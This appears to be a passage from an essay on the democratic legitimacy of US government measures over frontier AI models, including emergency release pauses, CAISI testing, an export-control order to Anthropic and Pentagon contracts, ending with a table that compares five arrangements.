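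The rescue law is a less encouraging example in two other respects. Lazar compares authorising an official to giving consent, which counts for less when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and most members of Congress did not expect the Treasury to buy bank shares with the money. Falling share prices also frightened members into acting, whereas the dangers of an unreleased model may be invisible until someone misuses it. The AI testing bills that have stalled since 2025 suggest that Congress struggles to act without a visible disaster.

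Even two weeks would have been too slow on 12 June, when officials acted within a day. For decisions like that, Congress would have to give the executive a power in advance and set limits on it. The threshold for a dangerous model may need frequent changes, but the rules for using the power don't, because they don't depend on what next year's models can do. For example, a law could let the commerce secretary pause a release for 14 days if the secretary gave written reasons to the developer and to congressional committees within 48 hours. A judge could hear the developer's objections before any extension.

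Mokrosinska's 2026 essay discusses an objection to such laws by the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. However carefully Congress lists the emergencies that justify special powers, a new crisis may not be on the list, and the government can then claim that the crisis itself justifies ignoring the law. This objection is strong against a list of permitted emergencies but weaker against time limits and duties to report, because Congress doesn't have to predict a crisis to require officials to explain themselves afterwards. A government could still break these rules, but it would be clear that it had done so.

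Exceptions can also become routine. Mokrosinska describes how the British government kept using a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold Cabinet minutes. The information commissioner warned that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional. Officials could likewise treat every frontier AI release as an emergency, because each new model may be the most capable so far.

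An expiry date can help by forcing a new decision once people know more, and it works better when Congress has to vote on renewal than when the executive can renew its own powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can extend an emergency each year, and presidents have kept the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 going for more than four decades. Two surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 came up for renewal in Congress several times, and lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree. Two years might suit an AI law, provided that officials had to publish an account of its use before Congress voted on renewal.

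That still leaves emergencies for which Congress has made no rules. Mokrosinska borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Owen between justifying an action and vindicating it. Officials justify an action with reasons they could have given beforehand. If no such reasons were available, people may still be glad afterward that the officials acted, which vindicates the action without making it lawful or setting a precedent.

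Lutnick's order to Anthropic could be vindicated in this way if a China-linked group was using Mythos, as one unnamed source claimed. But people can't conclude that without the evidence, which the government has not published. Secrecy that was reasonable during an emergency is harder to defend months later, when the danger has passed and only the officials' judgement is still in doubt.

### The five arrangements compared

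The table shows, for each decision, whether the people who made it had authority from the public, whether outsiders can learn the reasons, whether anyone can contest it and whether it has worked.

Government involvement probably adds the most legitimacy to CAISI testing. CAISI's testers have found serious flaws, and developers can reject their advice, so they need a public mandate less than officials who restrict a product do. Publishing more results would strengthen their claim to legitimacy. The White House Accord is easy to read but adds little legitimacy, because officials can't enforce it.

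The review framework has the weakest claim to legitimacy of the five. Officials use it to decide who gets a valuable product first, but Congress hasn't authorised it, and the public can see neither its rules nor its results. The export-control directive relied on a statute, but that statute may not have covered what Lutnick did. The legitimacy of the Pentagon contracts depends on how the software is used. Congress has clearly authorised the armed forces to buy software, but it has not decided whether they may use it to analyse Americans' personal data in bulk.

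| Arrangement | Did the public authorise it? | Can outsiders learn the reasons? | Can anyone contest it? | Has it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Only through the president's election | The text is public, but companies need not publish their audits | No one can enforce the Accord itself, though false claims about it could lead to lawsuits | Too early to tell; the first deadline is 31 December 2026 |
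| CAISI testing | Through general laws on government research | Partly; CAISI has published some results but not its agreements | Developers can ignore the advice; the public can only request records | It has found serious flaws, but most results are unpublished |
| Review framework | Only through an executive order | Very little; the rules and decisions are secret | The order gives no right of appeal, and a lawsuit would be difficult | Unknown |
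| Export-control directive | Through a 2018 law that may not cover it | Partly; the letter leaked, but the evidence did not | Yes, in court, but the government withdrew the order before any ruling | Disputed; Anthropic improved its safeguards, but customers lost the models for weeks |
| Pentagon contracts | Through procurement laws, without a vote on specific uses of AI | Partly; only some terms are public | Suppliers can sue, but people under surveillance may never know | Outsiders can't see enough to judge |
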